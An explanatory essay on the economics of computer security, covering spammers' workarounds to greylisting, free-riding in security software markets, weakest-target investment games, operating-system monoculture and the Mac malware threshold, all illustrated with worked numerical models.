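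Administrators still disagree about whether greylisting is worth using. In NetBSD-Users' *Greylisting* (2024), one wrote that spammers had adapted long ago and that greylisting did more harm than good. Another replied that he still saw plenty of programs in his server's log that tried to deliver mail only once, and a third agreed that greylisting blocked a lot of spam with little delay to real mail. Greylisting is still a built-in option in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, according to its July 2026 documentation.

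The forecasters were right that some spammers would add a retry, as Kelihos shows, but they greatly overestimated how quickly and widely this would happen. In one test, greylisting still stopped over a third of spam 15 years after Aarnio predicted it would work for only a few months. It seems to have lost some of its value since 2003, although Harris's 97% and the later figures measure different things.

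Whether wide adoption caused that loss is unknown, because nobody has measured how many servers use greylisting. Testing a server from outside would require the address of a real user on it. Nolisting is visible in public records, and Pagani and colleagues found it on only 0.52% of domains in 2015. Adoption alone cannot explain why Cutwail got past nolisting but never learned to get past greylisting, which was much more popular.

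### Cheap to write, costly to run

A better explanation is that some workarounds take more effort to run than others. Choosing the last server on a list is as easy as choosing the first, but to retry, a program has to record which messages failed, queue them and open a second connection for each. Levine said in 2022 that spammers don't bother retrying because they have plenty of other addresses and can just send more spam.

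A simple model shows how this choice depends on adoption. Suppose a botnet can make a fixed number of delivery attempts and has more addresses than it can use, and a share g of servers use greylisting. If the botnet never retries, it delivers 1 − g messages per attempt. If it retries whenever greylisting stops a message, each message takes 1 + g attempts on average, so the botnet delivers 1/(1 + g) messages per attempt. Stumpf's spammers send everything twice, so they deliver 1/2 message per attempt whatever the value of g.

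| Share of servers with greylisting | Never retry | Retry after a failure | Send everything twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

At 10% adoption, retrying after a failure increases deliveries by only about 1%. If keeping the queue uses up a share h of the botnet's capacity, retrying pays only when

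(1 − h)/(1 + g) > 1 − g, which simplifies to g² > h

With h = 10%, a retry is worthwhile for a spammer only if more than 32% of servers use greylisting. Sending everything twice is worthwhile only if more than 50% do. At lower levels of adoption, a spammer could therefore have the code for a retry and still have good reason not to use it.

In the earlier example with 100 deployers, attackers had to develop the workaround only once, so each new victim made it more profitable. Spammers have to retry every message, so having more victims does not reduce the work per message. Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on the share of servers that use greylisting, because this determines how many easier targets remain.

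A workaround that takes extra work each time it is used also leaves some of the total benefit in place. If 90% of servers use greylisting and every botnet retries, each botnet delivers 0.53 messages per attempt, compared with 1 if no servers used greylisting, so total spam falls by almost half. But servers with greylisting get as much spam as servers without it. Using it therefore brings a server roughly no private benefit, and administrators would have a strong incentive to free-ride on other servers' greylisting.

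The model's weakest assumption is that delivery attempts are scarce. Botnets run on other people's computers, and a spammer who has spare capacity or has run out of new addresses will find a retry worthwhile at any level of adoption. This may be why Kelihos retried and Cutwail did not, though the tests can't confirm it.

Blocklists can make retrying harder even if greylisting's delay rarely gives them time to list a spammer's address. Some spammers now relay their mail through ordinary home internet connections, and *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) found that this lets them switch quickly to a new IP address when the old one is blocklisted. But greylisting normally accepts a retry only from the address that made the first attempt. A spammer who changes addresses to avoid blocklists therefore has to start again with each greylisting server, while keeping the same address long enough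 to retry leaves more time for it to be blocklisted.

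## Security software and why only part of the market buys it

Around 2012, more than 80 companies sold security software, yet much of the market bought none. Competition on that scale usually pushes prices down until most people who want a product can afford it. *Hacker Behavior, Network Effects, and the Security Software Market* (Dey, Lahiri and Zhang, 2012) uses an economic model to explain why security software was different. In the model, there is a negative network effect because each sale lowers the threat to everyone else, which gives people who haven't bought the software less reason to buy it.

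### How one buyer lowers the threat to the rest

Direct attacks come straight from a hacker, while indirect attacks arrive through somebody else's infected computer, as when a worm copies itself from machine to machine. Good security software blocks attacks on the buyer's machine and stops that machine from infecting others. Each new buyer therefore reduces the indirect threat to everyone. In the earlier notation, U falls while D stays the same.

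Dey and colleagues find that the effect is stronger when hackers also choose some victims by their value. This is probably because the people with the most to lose buy protection first. That leaves the least valuable computers unprotected, and hackers gain less from attacking them.

Fabrizi, Lippert and Rodrigues-Neto (2016), in *Attack, defense, and the market for protection*, let attackers give up as well. Attackers in their model cannot see who has protection. Each attacks only if the possible gain exceeds a threshold that rises with the share of protected users. A user buys protection if

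s × δ > P

where s is what the user would lose, δ is the user's exposure to attack and P is the price. More protected users reduce δ directly, and they reduce it again by discouraging some attackers. Both effects lower what the remaining users will pay.

A third effect works in the opposite direction. When fewer attackers are active, there are fewer kinds of attack to defend against, so protection costs less to provide. Fabrizi and colleagues call this "economies of use". If sellers pass on the saving, adoption goes further than it otherwise would. In their study of cryptocurrency and ransomware, August, Dao and colleagues (2025) similarly assume that the number of users who have not installed security updates helps determine how many attackers enter.

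### Where adoption stops

A small example shows how this leaves part of the market without protection. Suppose that users' possible losses range evenly from $0 to $200, and that those with the most to lose buy first. Once a share m of users has bought the software, the next buyer stands to lose $200 × (1 − m). Without the software, a user has a 10% chance of infection by direct attack, plus an indirect risk of 40% multiplied by the share of users still unprotected. The software stops all infections. The most the next buyer will pay is therefore

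w(m) = 200(1 − m) × [0.1 + 0.4(1 − m)]

| Share who have bought | Next buyer's possible loss | Chance of infection without the software | Most the next buyer will pay | Most they would pay if the chance stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | 50% | $100 | $100 |
| 25% | $150 | 40% | $60 | $75 |
| 50% | $100 | 30% | $30 | $50 |
| 75% | $50 | 20% | $10 | $25 |
| 100% | $0 | 10% | $0 | $0 |

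Adoption stops where w(m) equals the price. At a price of $30, 50% of users buy the software. If the threat had stayed at its original level, 70% would have bought it. The additional 20% are free-riding. They would pay $30 if nobody else had the software, but they go without it because half the market has it. The other 30% wouldn't buy it in either case because they have too little to lose.

The gap widens when attackers choose victims by value. If direct attacks also fall in proportion to the average loss among unprotected users, adoption stops at about 45%.

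In Lelarge's general form of the same condition, the price equals the last buyer's possible loss multiplied by how much the software reduces risk at that level of adoption. This assumes that buyers correctly anticipate how many others will have protection. Real users don't know that number and may notice only that they and their friends have had few infections lately.

People may also buy nothing for reasons other than free-riding. Lelarge discusses an earlier model by Gordon and Loeb in which a user with no network may rationally spend nothing on security, either because the system is already fairly safe or because it is so vulnerable that protecting it would cost too much. Dey and colleagues present the network effect as a possible explanation of low coverage, but their model can't be used to determine how many of the people without security software were free-riding.

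### How better protection can reduce adoption

Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, studied adoption with the same network and infection rates as the earlier example of malware spreading between contacts. In their model, everyone faces the same possible loss and the same price, so differences in possible loss cannot explain why some people buy and others don't.

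Suppose first that the protection is perfect. Write c for the price as a fraction of the possible loss, and h for the share of all users who catch the malware. An unprotected user escapes direct infection with probability 0.99 and escapes infection from contacts with probability e^(−5h), where 5 is the average of ten contacts multiplied by the one-half chance that an infected contact passes the malware on. Adoption stops when the risk of going without protection equals the price:

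c = 1 − 0.99e^(−5h)

Only unprotected users catch the malware, and each has a probability c of doing so, which means that the unprotected share of the population is h/c. If the price is half the loss, h is 0.137 and the unprotected share is 27%, so adoption stops at 73%. Solving for other prices gives an adoption curve:

| Price as a share of the possible loss | Share of users who buy |
|---|---|
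| 90% | 49% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 2% | 90% |
| Below 1% | 100% |

Cutting the price from 50% of the loss to 10% brings in only another 8% of users, because each new buyer makes protection less necessary for the next. This may help explain why many people go without security software even when many vendors sell it. Everyone would buy only if competition pushed the price below 1% of the loss, which is the value of stopping direct infection alone.

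Free-riders are no better off than buyers. If an infection causes a loss of 1 and the software costs 0.5, a buyer pays 0.5 and a non-buyer expects to lose 0.5, so the average cost per user is 0.5. A planner would protect about 82% of users, lowering the average cost of purchases and infections combined to 0.42.

With the imperfect protection from the earlier example, a user still catches the malware from an infected contact with probability 0.1. At the same price, adoption of this product can reach 94%, compared with 73% for the perfect one. Lelarge and Bolot's explanation is that users of a weak product have to pool their efforts, whereas when the product improves, some of them can stop paying and free-ride on the rest.

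| Outcome when the price is half the loss | Share who buy | Share infected | Average cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect protection | 73% | 14% | 0.50 |
| Imperfect protection, high adoption | 94% | 26% | 0.73 |
| Imperfect protection, no adoption | 0% | 99% | 0.99 |

The perfect product has fewer buyers than an imperfect one, but it leaves fewer people infected and costs everyone less. Adoption is therefore a poor measure of how well a defence works, at least across products of different quality.

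### When adopters need one another

The imperfect product has two possible outcomes because, as in the earlier example, its private benefit starts at 0.36 of the loss and rises as others adopt it. The starting benefit is below the price of 0.5, so nobody wants to buy first.

At a price of 0.5, the tipping point comes when about 70% of users have the product. Below that level, buyers regret their purchase and adoption falls back to zero. Above it, the next user gains by buying, and adoption climbs on its own to 94%, where free-riding stops it. At a price of 0.4, the tipping point drops to about 25%, and below 0.36 adoption starts without any help.

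Lelarge and Bolot also consider a product that stops direct infection but not infection from contacts. The private benefit of buying it keeps rising until everyone has adopted it, because protection from direct attack is worth little to someone whose contacts will infect them anyway. Over a range of prices, it can be rational for each user to buy if everyone else does but not if nobody else does. When both outcomes are possible, the group is always better off if everyone buys. Signed email poses a similar problem.

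### Attackers who pick the weakest target

In Lelarge and Bolot's model, direct attacks arrive at random rather than targeting people without protection. Lelarge describes adding a strategic attacker as an important extension. If attackers choose the least protected target, people can end up spending too much on protection.

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) analysed this case as a "weakest target" game in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*. In its simplest version, the attacker always succeeds against the least protected user, so protection can only divert the attack to someone else. If all users spend the same amount, any one can escape by spending slightly more, so spending rises. Eventually protection costs so much that someone does better by spending nothing and accepting the attack, and then the others can cut back too. No fixed set of spending levels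 is therefore stable. In equilibrium, users choose their spending at random so that others cannot reliably outspend them.

Suppose ten users face an attack that costs its victim $100. If backups or other ways to limit the loss are too expensive, Grossklags and colleagues' equations imply that users spend an average of $90 each on protection. The group spends $900 and still loses $100 to the attacker. A planner would leave one user unprotected and have the other nine spend a token amount, for a total of just over $100 including the loss.

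In another version, full protection does stop the attack. Everyone then buys it if it costs no more than self-insurance, meaning measures such as backups that make up for a loss. For the group as a whole, however, protecting everyone is better only if it costs less in total than insuring a single victim. Otherwise it is cheaper to leave the attacker one easy target, preferably a honeypot, a decoy computer with nothing valuable on it.

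The same study finds the opposite problem when safety depends on everyone's average effort. With ten users, a person who spends $1 on protection receives only a tenth of the benefit, so people almost always spend too little.

de Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting shared information in networks*, show how both problems can arise in a single model. Several organisations each own one confidential document and may share copies with the others. An attacker breaks into one organisation and takes every document there. Each organisation chooses a protection level q, the chance that an attack on it fails, and pays q²/2. A random attacker is equally likely to choose any organisation. A strategic attacker sees all the protection levels first, and aims at the organisations that offer the most, although precise targeting costs extra. For five identical organisations, with the model's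 two cost settings equal to 1, the formulas give these protection levels:

| Documents held by each organisation | Level chosen against a random attacker | Level chosen against a strategic attacker | Best level for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharing) | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 5 (everything shared) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

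With no sharing, each organisation tries to be a less attractive target than its neighbours, but since all five do the same, each still faces a one in five chance of attack. Protection and expected losses together cost each organisation 0.24, which is more than the 0.18 it would pay at the best level of protection, and even more than the 0.20 it would lose if nobody had any protection.

When the organisations share all their documents, one gains nothing by diverting the attacker to another, because the other has the same documents. Most of the benefit of protecting a copy also goes to the other owners, so each organisation spends too little on security, even though the attacker is strategic.

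The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how attackers respond to an individual's protection. If attackers cannot see the protection or ignore it, a user who buys it makes other people safer, and users as a group buy too little. If attackers look for weak protection, the same purchase can send them to somebody else, as happened with some of the advertised Fords in Mexico. Users then spend too much, unless they share enough of each other's losses. Dey and colleagues find that the negative network effect is stronger when attackers pick victims only by their wealth, so such targeting does not reverse the first result.

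de Witte and colleagues give a real example of each kind of attack. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected about 200,000 computers whose operators had not installed an available patch, whoever they were. The 2016 theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee had a specific target. Ordinary security software for home computers deals mostly with attacks of the WannaCry kind, so free-riding seems the more likely problem there. A company that holds valuable secrets and shares few of them has more reason to worry about an arms race with its peers.

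### Subsidies, mandates and bundling

The US government's 2003 strategy for cyberspace, which Lelarge and Bolot quote, called for government action where market failures cause too little investment in security. The right remedy depends on the product and the attacker.

In the $30 software example, adoption stops at 50%. One more buyer at that point would save other users $10 in expected losses, but has no reason to take this into account. A subsidy of about $7 per copy would correct this and raise adoption to 58%. The average cost per user, counting the software, the subsidy and the remaining infections, would fall from $22.50 to $22.13. The gain is small, and most of the subsidy would go to people who would have bought the software anyway.

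A mandate would do worse. Everyone would have the software and nobody would catch the malware, but the average cost would rise to $30 because people with almost nothing to lose would have to buy it too. Bundling the software with a product everyone already has would also give full coverage, and would beat the unsubsidised market if it brought the cost below $22.50 per copy. That seems achievable, since an extra copy costs almost nothing to make and the seller no longer has to find each customer separately.

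A mandate appears to help much more when protection is imperfect. In Lelarge and Bolot's network, requiring everyone to buy the perfect product at a price of half the loss would leave the average cost at 0.50, the same as in the market without a mandate. For the imperfect product, a mandate would reduce the average cost from 0.73 or 0.99 to 0.50, because nobody would be left to catch the malware directly and start an outbreak. But enforcement would have to be strict. If just 2% of users ignored the mandate, about 12% of all users would catch the malware.

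A temporary subsidy could also work for the imperfect product. It would need to bring the price below 36% of the loss to attract the first buyers, and could end once adoption had passed the tipping point of 70%. The perfect product has no tipping point, so adoption would fall back when the subsidy ended.

Other proposals change what users pay for the software itself. *Network software security and user incentives* (2006) compares letting users decide whether to install security patches with requiring them to patch, paying a rebate to those who do, and taxing use of the software. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* considers a discount for users who give up the right to refuse updates and let the producer install them automatically. Users with a good reason to control their own updates can pay more to keep that right, which avoids one drawback of a mandate.

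Lelarge and Bolot favour insurance as a way to increase security on the internet. An insurer could, for example, charge protected customers less. But, as with LoJack, an insurer with a small share of the market has little reason to reward its customers for the benefit their protection brings to other insurers' customers.

Against attackers who pick the weakest target, subsidies can make things worse by encouraging people to outspend one another. de Witte and colleagues report that Bachrach and others have proposed taxing security spending in such cases. If the government misjudged the attackers, a tax would reduce protection against random attacks, which is already too low. A honeypot avoids this problem because it draws selective attackers away without discouraging anyone from protecting themselves.

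Another drawback of bundling is that attackers have much more reason to build a workaround when everyone receives the same product than when 80 vendors divide the market. Lelarge and Bolot's model leaves this out because its attackers never learn to defeat the software.

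## Windows, Mac and the case for mixed software

In 2003, nearly every personal computer ran Microsoft Windows, so they shared its flaws. That September, seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that this put whole societies at risk and that governments should require a mixture of operating systems. They cited one estimate that Windows made up 94% of consumer systems sold in the United States and another that put its market share above 97%. The report's publisher was a computer industry association that had warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft.

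### The case against one operating system

A worm can copy itself only to machines with a flaw it exploits, and in a monoculture nearly every machine has the same flaws. Geer and colleagues call the result a "cascade failure" and give the Nimda and Slammer worms as examples. Spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns, but not against a worm if they run the same software.

Patches did not solve the problem. Microsoft had issued 39 in 2003 by mid-September, about one a week. Many home users didn't understand them, and operators of critical systems were afraid to install them untested. The patch that would have stopped the Slammer worm had been available for six months when the worm struck.

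Users also found it hard to leave Windows. Microsoft tied Office closely to it, and people needed Office to exchange documents with other Office users. A person who chose Windows gained this compatibility but slightly raised everyone's risk. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer equally good versions of Office for rival systems. They also proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

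They wrote that this cap would make the monoculture risk moot, but that seems too optimistic. In the earlier example of malware spreading through a network, each infected computer infects five others on average if every computer is vulnerable. If only a share s are vulnerable, the average is 5s. An outbreak dies out only when 5s is below 1, so s must be below 20%. With 94% of computers vulnerable, a large outbreak reaches about 93% of all computers. With 50% vulnerable, it still reaches about 45%, so the cap would cut the damage by about half but not stop the malware from spreading.

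### Cost, compatibility and targeted attacks

Critics replied that a common system saves a lot of money. Geer, Jardine and Leverett acknowledge in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (2020) that it reduces the cost of training and maintenance and gives employers more programmers to choose from. The economist Stan Liebowitz had estimated that breaking up Microsoft would cost as much as $300 billion over three years, and critics expected compulsory diversity to cost more. Geer and colleagues, however, cited an estimate that malware did up to $107 billion of damage worldwide in 2003. Both figures are rough, and mixed systems would have prevented only part of the damage, so the cost objection is serious.

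Compatibility also made it harder for Microsoft to repair Windows. In a talk that USENIX published, Geer said the company could not fix its security problems unless it stopped supporting older programs.

Other critics doubted that the alternatives were safer. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg pointed out that 16 of the 29 security advisories issued in one year by CERT, an organisation that warns about software flaws, involved Linux or other open-source products. He added that Macs regularly had viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple had a larger market share. But the case for diversity only requires rival systems to have different flaws, not fewer. Gartenberg's point about popularity is more damaging, because it means a rival system may lose some of its safety as people switch to it.

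Diversity also does little against an attacker who wants to break into one particular organisation, since that attacker can study whatever the organisation runs. Using two operating systems may even give the attacker two ways in. Geer and colleagues did not offer diversity as the answer to targeted attacks. They thought society could identify and closely guard its few irreplaceable systems, and that the danger of cascades lay among the many ordinary computers that nobody guards.

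Microsoft later found a way to add some diversity without losing compatibility. In March 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble the layout of its code, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Programs sit at different memory addresses on different computers as a result, so an exploit that depends on a fixed address usually fails. Geer, who had lost his job at a security consultancy after the 2003 report, felt "total vindication".

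However, ;login:'s *Musings* (2012), a column in a magazine for system administrators, concluded from data on millions of Windows machines that such features had done little to reduce the amount of malware. One reason may be that attackers had changed their methods. By 2011, most Windows malware worked by tricking people into installing it, according to Engadget's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011). Scrambling memory addresses doesn't stop people from installing malware, whereas Windows malware normally won't run on a Mac.

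### When a Mac becomes the better target

O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to work out how popular the Mac could become before attackers started to target it.

Suppose that every Windows user has antivirus software that stops a share d of attacks, and that no Mac user has any. Macs make up a share f of all computers, and an infected computer is worth v to an attacker whichever system it runs. Attacking Windows then brings in (1 − d)(1 − f)v per computer in the population, and attacking Macs brings in fv. Macs are the better target when

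fv > (1 − d)(1 − f)v, or f/(1 − f) > 1 − d

Solving for f gives the threshold:

f > (1 − d)/(2 − d)

With O'Donnell's assumption of d = 0.8, this is 0.2/1.2, or about 16.7%. The result matches the one-sixth that SecurityBrief UK quotes from the paper. The threshold depends heavily on how well antivirus software works:

| Share of attacks on Windows that antivirus stops | Mac share at which Macs become the better target |
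|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 62% | 27.5% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* reports that O'Donnell gave a threshold of about 6% for antivirus that is 90% effective, but the equation gives 9.1%.

In this model, using a Mac is itself a defence, and it has an extreme negative network effect. Mac users face no attacks until the Mac's market share passes the threshold, at which point attackers abandon Windows and every attack on a Mac succeeds. Better antivirus on Windows lowers the threshold, which is a form of displacement. If Macs had equally good antivirus, the threshold would return to 50%.

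The threshold also depends on the assumption that all Windows users have antivirus. If only three quarters of them have it and it stops 93% of attacks, it stops about 70% of attacks on Windows users overall. The threshold then rises from 6.5% to 23%, so free-riding by Windows users helps to protect Mac users.

### Mac malware at 11%

Attackers targeted Macs before Macs reached 16.7% of the market. In May 2011, a fake antivirus program called MacDefender stole credit card numbers from Mac users, and criminals were selling the first kit for building Mac malware. In April 2012, the Flashback malware infected around 700,000 Macs. According to ;login:, Macs then had about 11% of the market.

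In a Forbes article that MacSurfer reprinted, Andy Greenberg asked O'Donnell what had gone wrong. O'Donnell replied that antivirus had improved more than he expected. In a test the previous month, the weakest product had detected 93.1% of malware. Greenberg put 93% into the equation and got a threshold of 6.5%, which Macs had passed years earlier.

This explanation may be right, but the figures are too uncertain to confirm it. An antivirus product can score well on a collection of malware samples and still miss many new ones. Geer, Jardine and Leverett cite a 2011 study in which antivirus stopped only 62% of malware at first exposure, which would put the threshold at 27.5%. Estimates of the Mac's share also vary. Engadget cites web traffic figures from February 2011 that put it between 11.7% and 17.6% in the United States, Canada and several European countries, while worldwide figures for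 2012 in Low End Mac's *Mac (In)security* add up to only about 6.5% for the four main versions of the Mac system. Depending on the figures used, Flashback appeared after the Mac reached the threshold, around the time it did, or well before.

A simpler explanation is that malware can be worth writing for Macs even when Windows is more profitable. The threshold assumes that an attacker must choose one system. Someone who already attacks Windows, or who finds Windows crowded with competitors, only needs to earn more from Macs than the extra cost of attacking them. Suppose there are a billion computers, 5% of them Macs, and an attack reaches one Mac in a thousand and earns $1 from each Mac it reaches. The attack brings in $50,000, so it is worthwhile if the malware costs less than that to develop and run, however much Windows attacks earn.

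O'Donnell acknowledged that his model leaves out the cost of learning to attack a new system. An expert told Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* that this cost was still high in 2012 because there was no real market for Mac malware tools. Attackers could buy Windows malware for hundreds or thousands of dollars, but most had to build their own Mac tools. Kits like the one on sale in 2011 would lower that cost, and Macs could then become worth attacking even if their market share didn't grow.

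Flashback also shows that different operating systems can share a flaw. It exploited a weakness in Java, a system for running programs on both Windows and Mac. Oracle, which maintained Java, had already released a fix, but Apple took another 48 days to provide it for Macs. Almost two thirds of the infected Macs ran a version called Snow Leopard, although the newer Lion was just as common. Lion did not come with Java installed, which probably explains much of the difference.

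Mac malware kept growing after Flashback, but attackers never moved away from Windows en masse. Splunk's *Catching the Coldroot RAT* (2019) cites figures from the testing firm AV-TEST, which counted 93,221 new Mac malware variants in 2018, more than three times the previous year's count. It counted 67.87 million for Windows, or about 730 for each Mac variant. These counts do not measure successful attacks, since attackers can automatically generate thousands of variants of the same program. But the gap is so large that Mac users were probably still much safer from mass attacks. A minority system can also avoid accidental failures, as Macs did when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers in 2024.

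### The effective number of systems

A market with three operating systems is hardly diverse if one of them has 91% of the users. Neti, Somayaji and Locasto, in *Software diversity* (2012), offer a way to measure diversity. They draw a graph that links each computer, or host, to every vulnerability it has. If 100 hosts have three vulnerabilities each, spread evenly over ten, an attacker who exploits one vulnerability can compromise 30 hosts. If all 100 hosts have the same three, an attacker who exploits any one of them can compromise every host.

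Write pᵢ for the share of all the lines that lead to vulnerability i. The diversity number is

Nₐ = (Σ pᵢᵃ)^(1/(1 − a))

It can be read as the effective number of systems, meaning the number of equally common systems that would be just as diverse. The setting a determines how much weight the most common systems get. At a = 0, the formula simply counts systems, and at a = 2 it becomes 1/Σpᵢ². The case a = 1 is a limit, equal to the exponential of Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. Treating each operating system or browser as a single vulnerability, and using the market shares for 2011 in Neti and colleagues, gives:

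| Market | Simple count (a = 0) | Effective number (a = 1) | Effective number (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems (91%, 6%, 3%) | 3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Browsers (56%, 23%, 21%) | 3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Three systems with equal shares | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last column shows the effective number of operating systems, which is 1 divided by the chance that two computers chosen at random run the same one. That chance was 83%, which gives an effective number of 1.2. The chance equals the sum of the squared market shares, which economists multiply by 10,000 to measure how concentrated a market is. They consider a market very concentrated above 2,500, the score for four equal competitors, and operating systems scored about 8,300. The 50% cap that Geer proposed in 2003 would raise the effective number to at least 2.

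Neti and colleagues also weight each product by its number of reported vulnerabilities. For the three operating systems and three browsers together, this reduces the effective number at a = 2 from 3.2 to 2.5, because Windows had both the most users and many reported flaws. The difference in flaws was smaller than the 2003 report's estimate of 15 to 35 times as many in Windows as in rival systems. That estimate was based on Windows having four to six times as much code, and on complexity growing with the square of code size. In 2011 the database listed 244 vulnerabilities for Windows, and 204 and 57 for the other two systems. These counts depend on how hard people looked, and Microsoft had spent years improving its security by then.

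Market shares can make a population look more diverse than it is, because they don't account for flaws that products share. In the full graph, the Java flaw would have a line to every unpatched computer with Java, whatever its operating system. Neti and colleagues conclude that diversity would work well only if computers shared far fewer vulnerabilities, which they think would require the software on each one to behave differently.

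### Who would switch?

Even if alternatives exist, people may not use them. Neti and colleagues start with two hosts that both run software an attacker has just compromised. Each can stay or switch to the one alternative. Switching costs w, and sharing a system with the other host costs c, because a shared system attracts more attacks. If w is less than c, the best outcome is for exactly one of them to switch, but each would rather the other did it. Without coordination, each stays with probability

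(c + w)/(2c)

If each host loses 10 by sharing a system with the other and 4 by switching, each stays 70% of the time. Both stay 49% of the time and both switch 9% of the time, so they end up on the same system 58% of the time. Even if a host loses nothing by switching, they choose the same system half the time. Some coordination would therefore help, even when good alternatives are easy to adopt.

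For a larger population, Neti and colleagues define the cost of using a system with x users as

Π(x) = risk(x) − share(x)

where risk(x) is the added danger of attack and share(x) is the convenience of using common software. Suppose that 100 hosts all start on one system and can move to any of three alternatives. Let Π(x) equal x, so that each additional user of a system costs every user of it 1 unit, and let switching cost 20 units. If y hosts move to each alternative, 100 − 3y stay. Hosts stop moving when both choices cost the same:

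100 − 3y = y + 20

This gives y = 20, so 40 hosts stay and 20 move to each alternative. Those who stay pay 40 units each, and those who move pay 20 for sharing plus 20 for switching. Other switching costs give these results:

| Cost of switching | Hosts that stay | Hosts on each alternative | Effective number of systems (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 55 | 15 | 2.7 |
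| 60 | 70 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 80 | 85 | 5 | 1.4 |

Moderate switching costs reduce diversity only slightly, but high ones eliminate most of it. Switching would have to cost 88 units, nearly the full cost of sharing a system with everybody, to leave 91 hosts on the original system, like the 91% on Windows in 2011. This supports the 2003 report's emphasis on lock-in, since making it easier to leave could increase diversity without imposing a cap.

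The hosts that stay also free-ride on those that leave, because their cost falls from 100 to 40 although they do nothing. A planner would move a few more hosts, leaving about 33 on the original system, but this would reduce the average cost only from 40 units to about 39.3. In this example, the market comes close to the best outcome without a planner.

That conclusion depends on risk growing faster than convenience as a system gains users. If convenience grows faster, Π falls with each new user and everyone has a reason to stay on the most popular system. Geer's critics and supporters disagree mainly about which grows faster, and the model can't settle this because nobody has measured Π. Neti and colleagues suggest collecting data from hacking competitions in which teams could choose between two programs for each task and could see what the other teams were running.

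### Popularity as a cost

Some buyers do consider a program's popularity. The technology chief of one national company said it had switched from a leading business program to a much less popular one. The leading program had better support, he said, but "everything we get, an army of hackers and script-kiddies gets, too". Galbreth and Shor tell this story in *The Impact of Malicious Agents on the Enterprise Software Industry* to motivate a model of two competing programs, in which the chance of a successful attack rises with the number of users.

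A small version of their model shows how attackers can keep a weaker product in use. Suppose two programs have the same price, but one is worth $60 more to everybody. Tastes also differ, adding up to $50 to the value of one program or the other for each user. Without attackers, everyone buys the better program. Now suppose each user expects to lose $100 a year to attacks, multiplied by their program's market share. The better program then gets only 70% of the market. Its users expect to lose $70 each, while users of the other expect to lose $30, and that $40 difference is enough to keep 30% of people on the weaker program.

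The makers of both programs may therefore profit from attacks. If a bigger market share makes a program less attractive to customers, cutting its price wins fewer of them, so the makers compete less fiercely and can charge more. Galbreth and Shor find that this weakens their incentive to improve security, especially when the products are similar.

Software that is safer because few people use it also tends to lose that advantage if people switch to it for safety. The Firefox browser grew from 3.5% of the market in 2004 to about 23% in 2009, partly because people thought it was safer than Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Attacks on Firefox increased as it grew.

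### Arce's models of security and market share

Arce (2018), in *Malware and market share*, asks what market shares would result if users and attackers both chose freely between two platforms. Let p and q be the chances that platforms 1 and 2 stop an attack, and s the market share of platform 1. In the workshop version, *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016), an attacker's expected gain from platform 1 is (1 − p)s². One factor of s reflects the value of a bigger network to an attacker, and the other the share of users who have chosen that platform. If attackers target both platforms, both must pay equally well:

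(1 − p)s² = (1 − q)(1 − s)²

s/(1 − s) = √[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

A platform that lets through a quarter as many attacks as its rival therefore has twice as many users. To hold a large lead, a platform must let through far fewer. If the rival stops 80% of attacks, a platform with 90% of the market needs to stop about 99.75%.

The formula describes real markets poorly. Arce gives shares of 91% for Windows and 7.5% for the Mac in 2016. Under the formula, those shares would mean that Windows let through about 147 times fewer attacks than the Mac, yet the expert in Scientific American saw no big difference in security between recent versions of the two systems. Lock-in and the choice of available programs probably explain far more of Microsoft's lead than security does. The formula is more useful as a warning that a growing platform needs to improve its security faster than it gains users.

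### When stronger defence fails to help

In the 2018 model, each platform's security is fixed. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) lets the platforms choose it. Stronger defence deters attackers, but it also attracts users, and a larger user base attracts attackers. If the larger user base attracts more attackers than the defence deters, a platform that improves its defence can end up with more attacks.

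A numerical example shows when this happens. Suppose an attack costs $10 to launch. It earns the attacker $100 if the platform doesn't detect it, and loses the attacker $100 if the platform does. With a detection rate of p, the expected profit is

$100(1 − p) − $100p − $10 = $90 − $200p

Attackers weigh this profit by the platform's share of users. Two platforms that each have half the users and detect 20% of attacks offer a profit of $50 and are equally attractive. If one raises its detection rate to 30%, the profit from attacking it falls to $30. With the same market share, it becomes the less attractive target. But if its better security brings in enough users, attackers prefer it despite the lower profit. The tipping point is where

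30s = 50(1 − s)

which gives a market share of 62.5%. Stronger defence therefore attracts more attackers if it increases the platform's share by more than 12.5 percentage points.

This can happen only while attacks are profitable. Above a detection rate of 45%, the average attack loses money, and once both platforms pass that point, a larger market share no longer attracts attackers. A modest improvement is therefore most likely to backfire on poorly defended platforms. Even then, their users may be safer, because each attack now succeeds 70% of the time instead of 80%, so successful attacks increase only if total attacks rise by more than about 14%.

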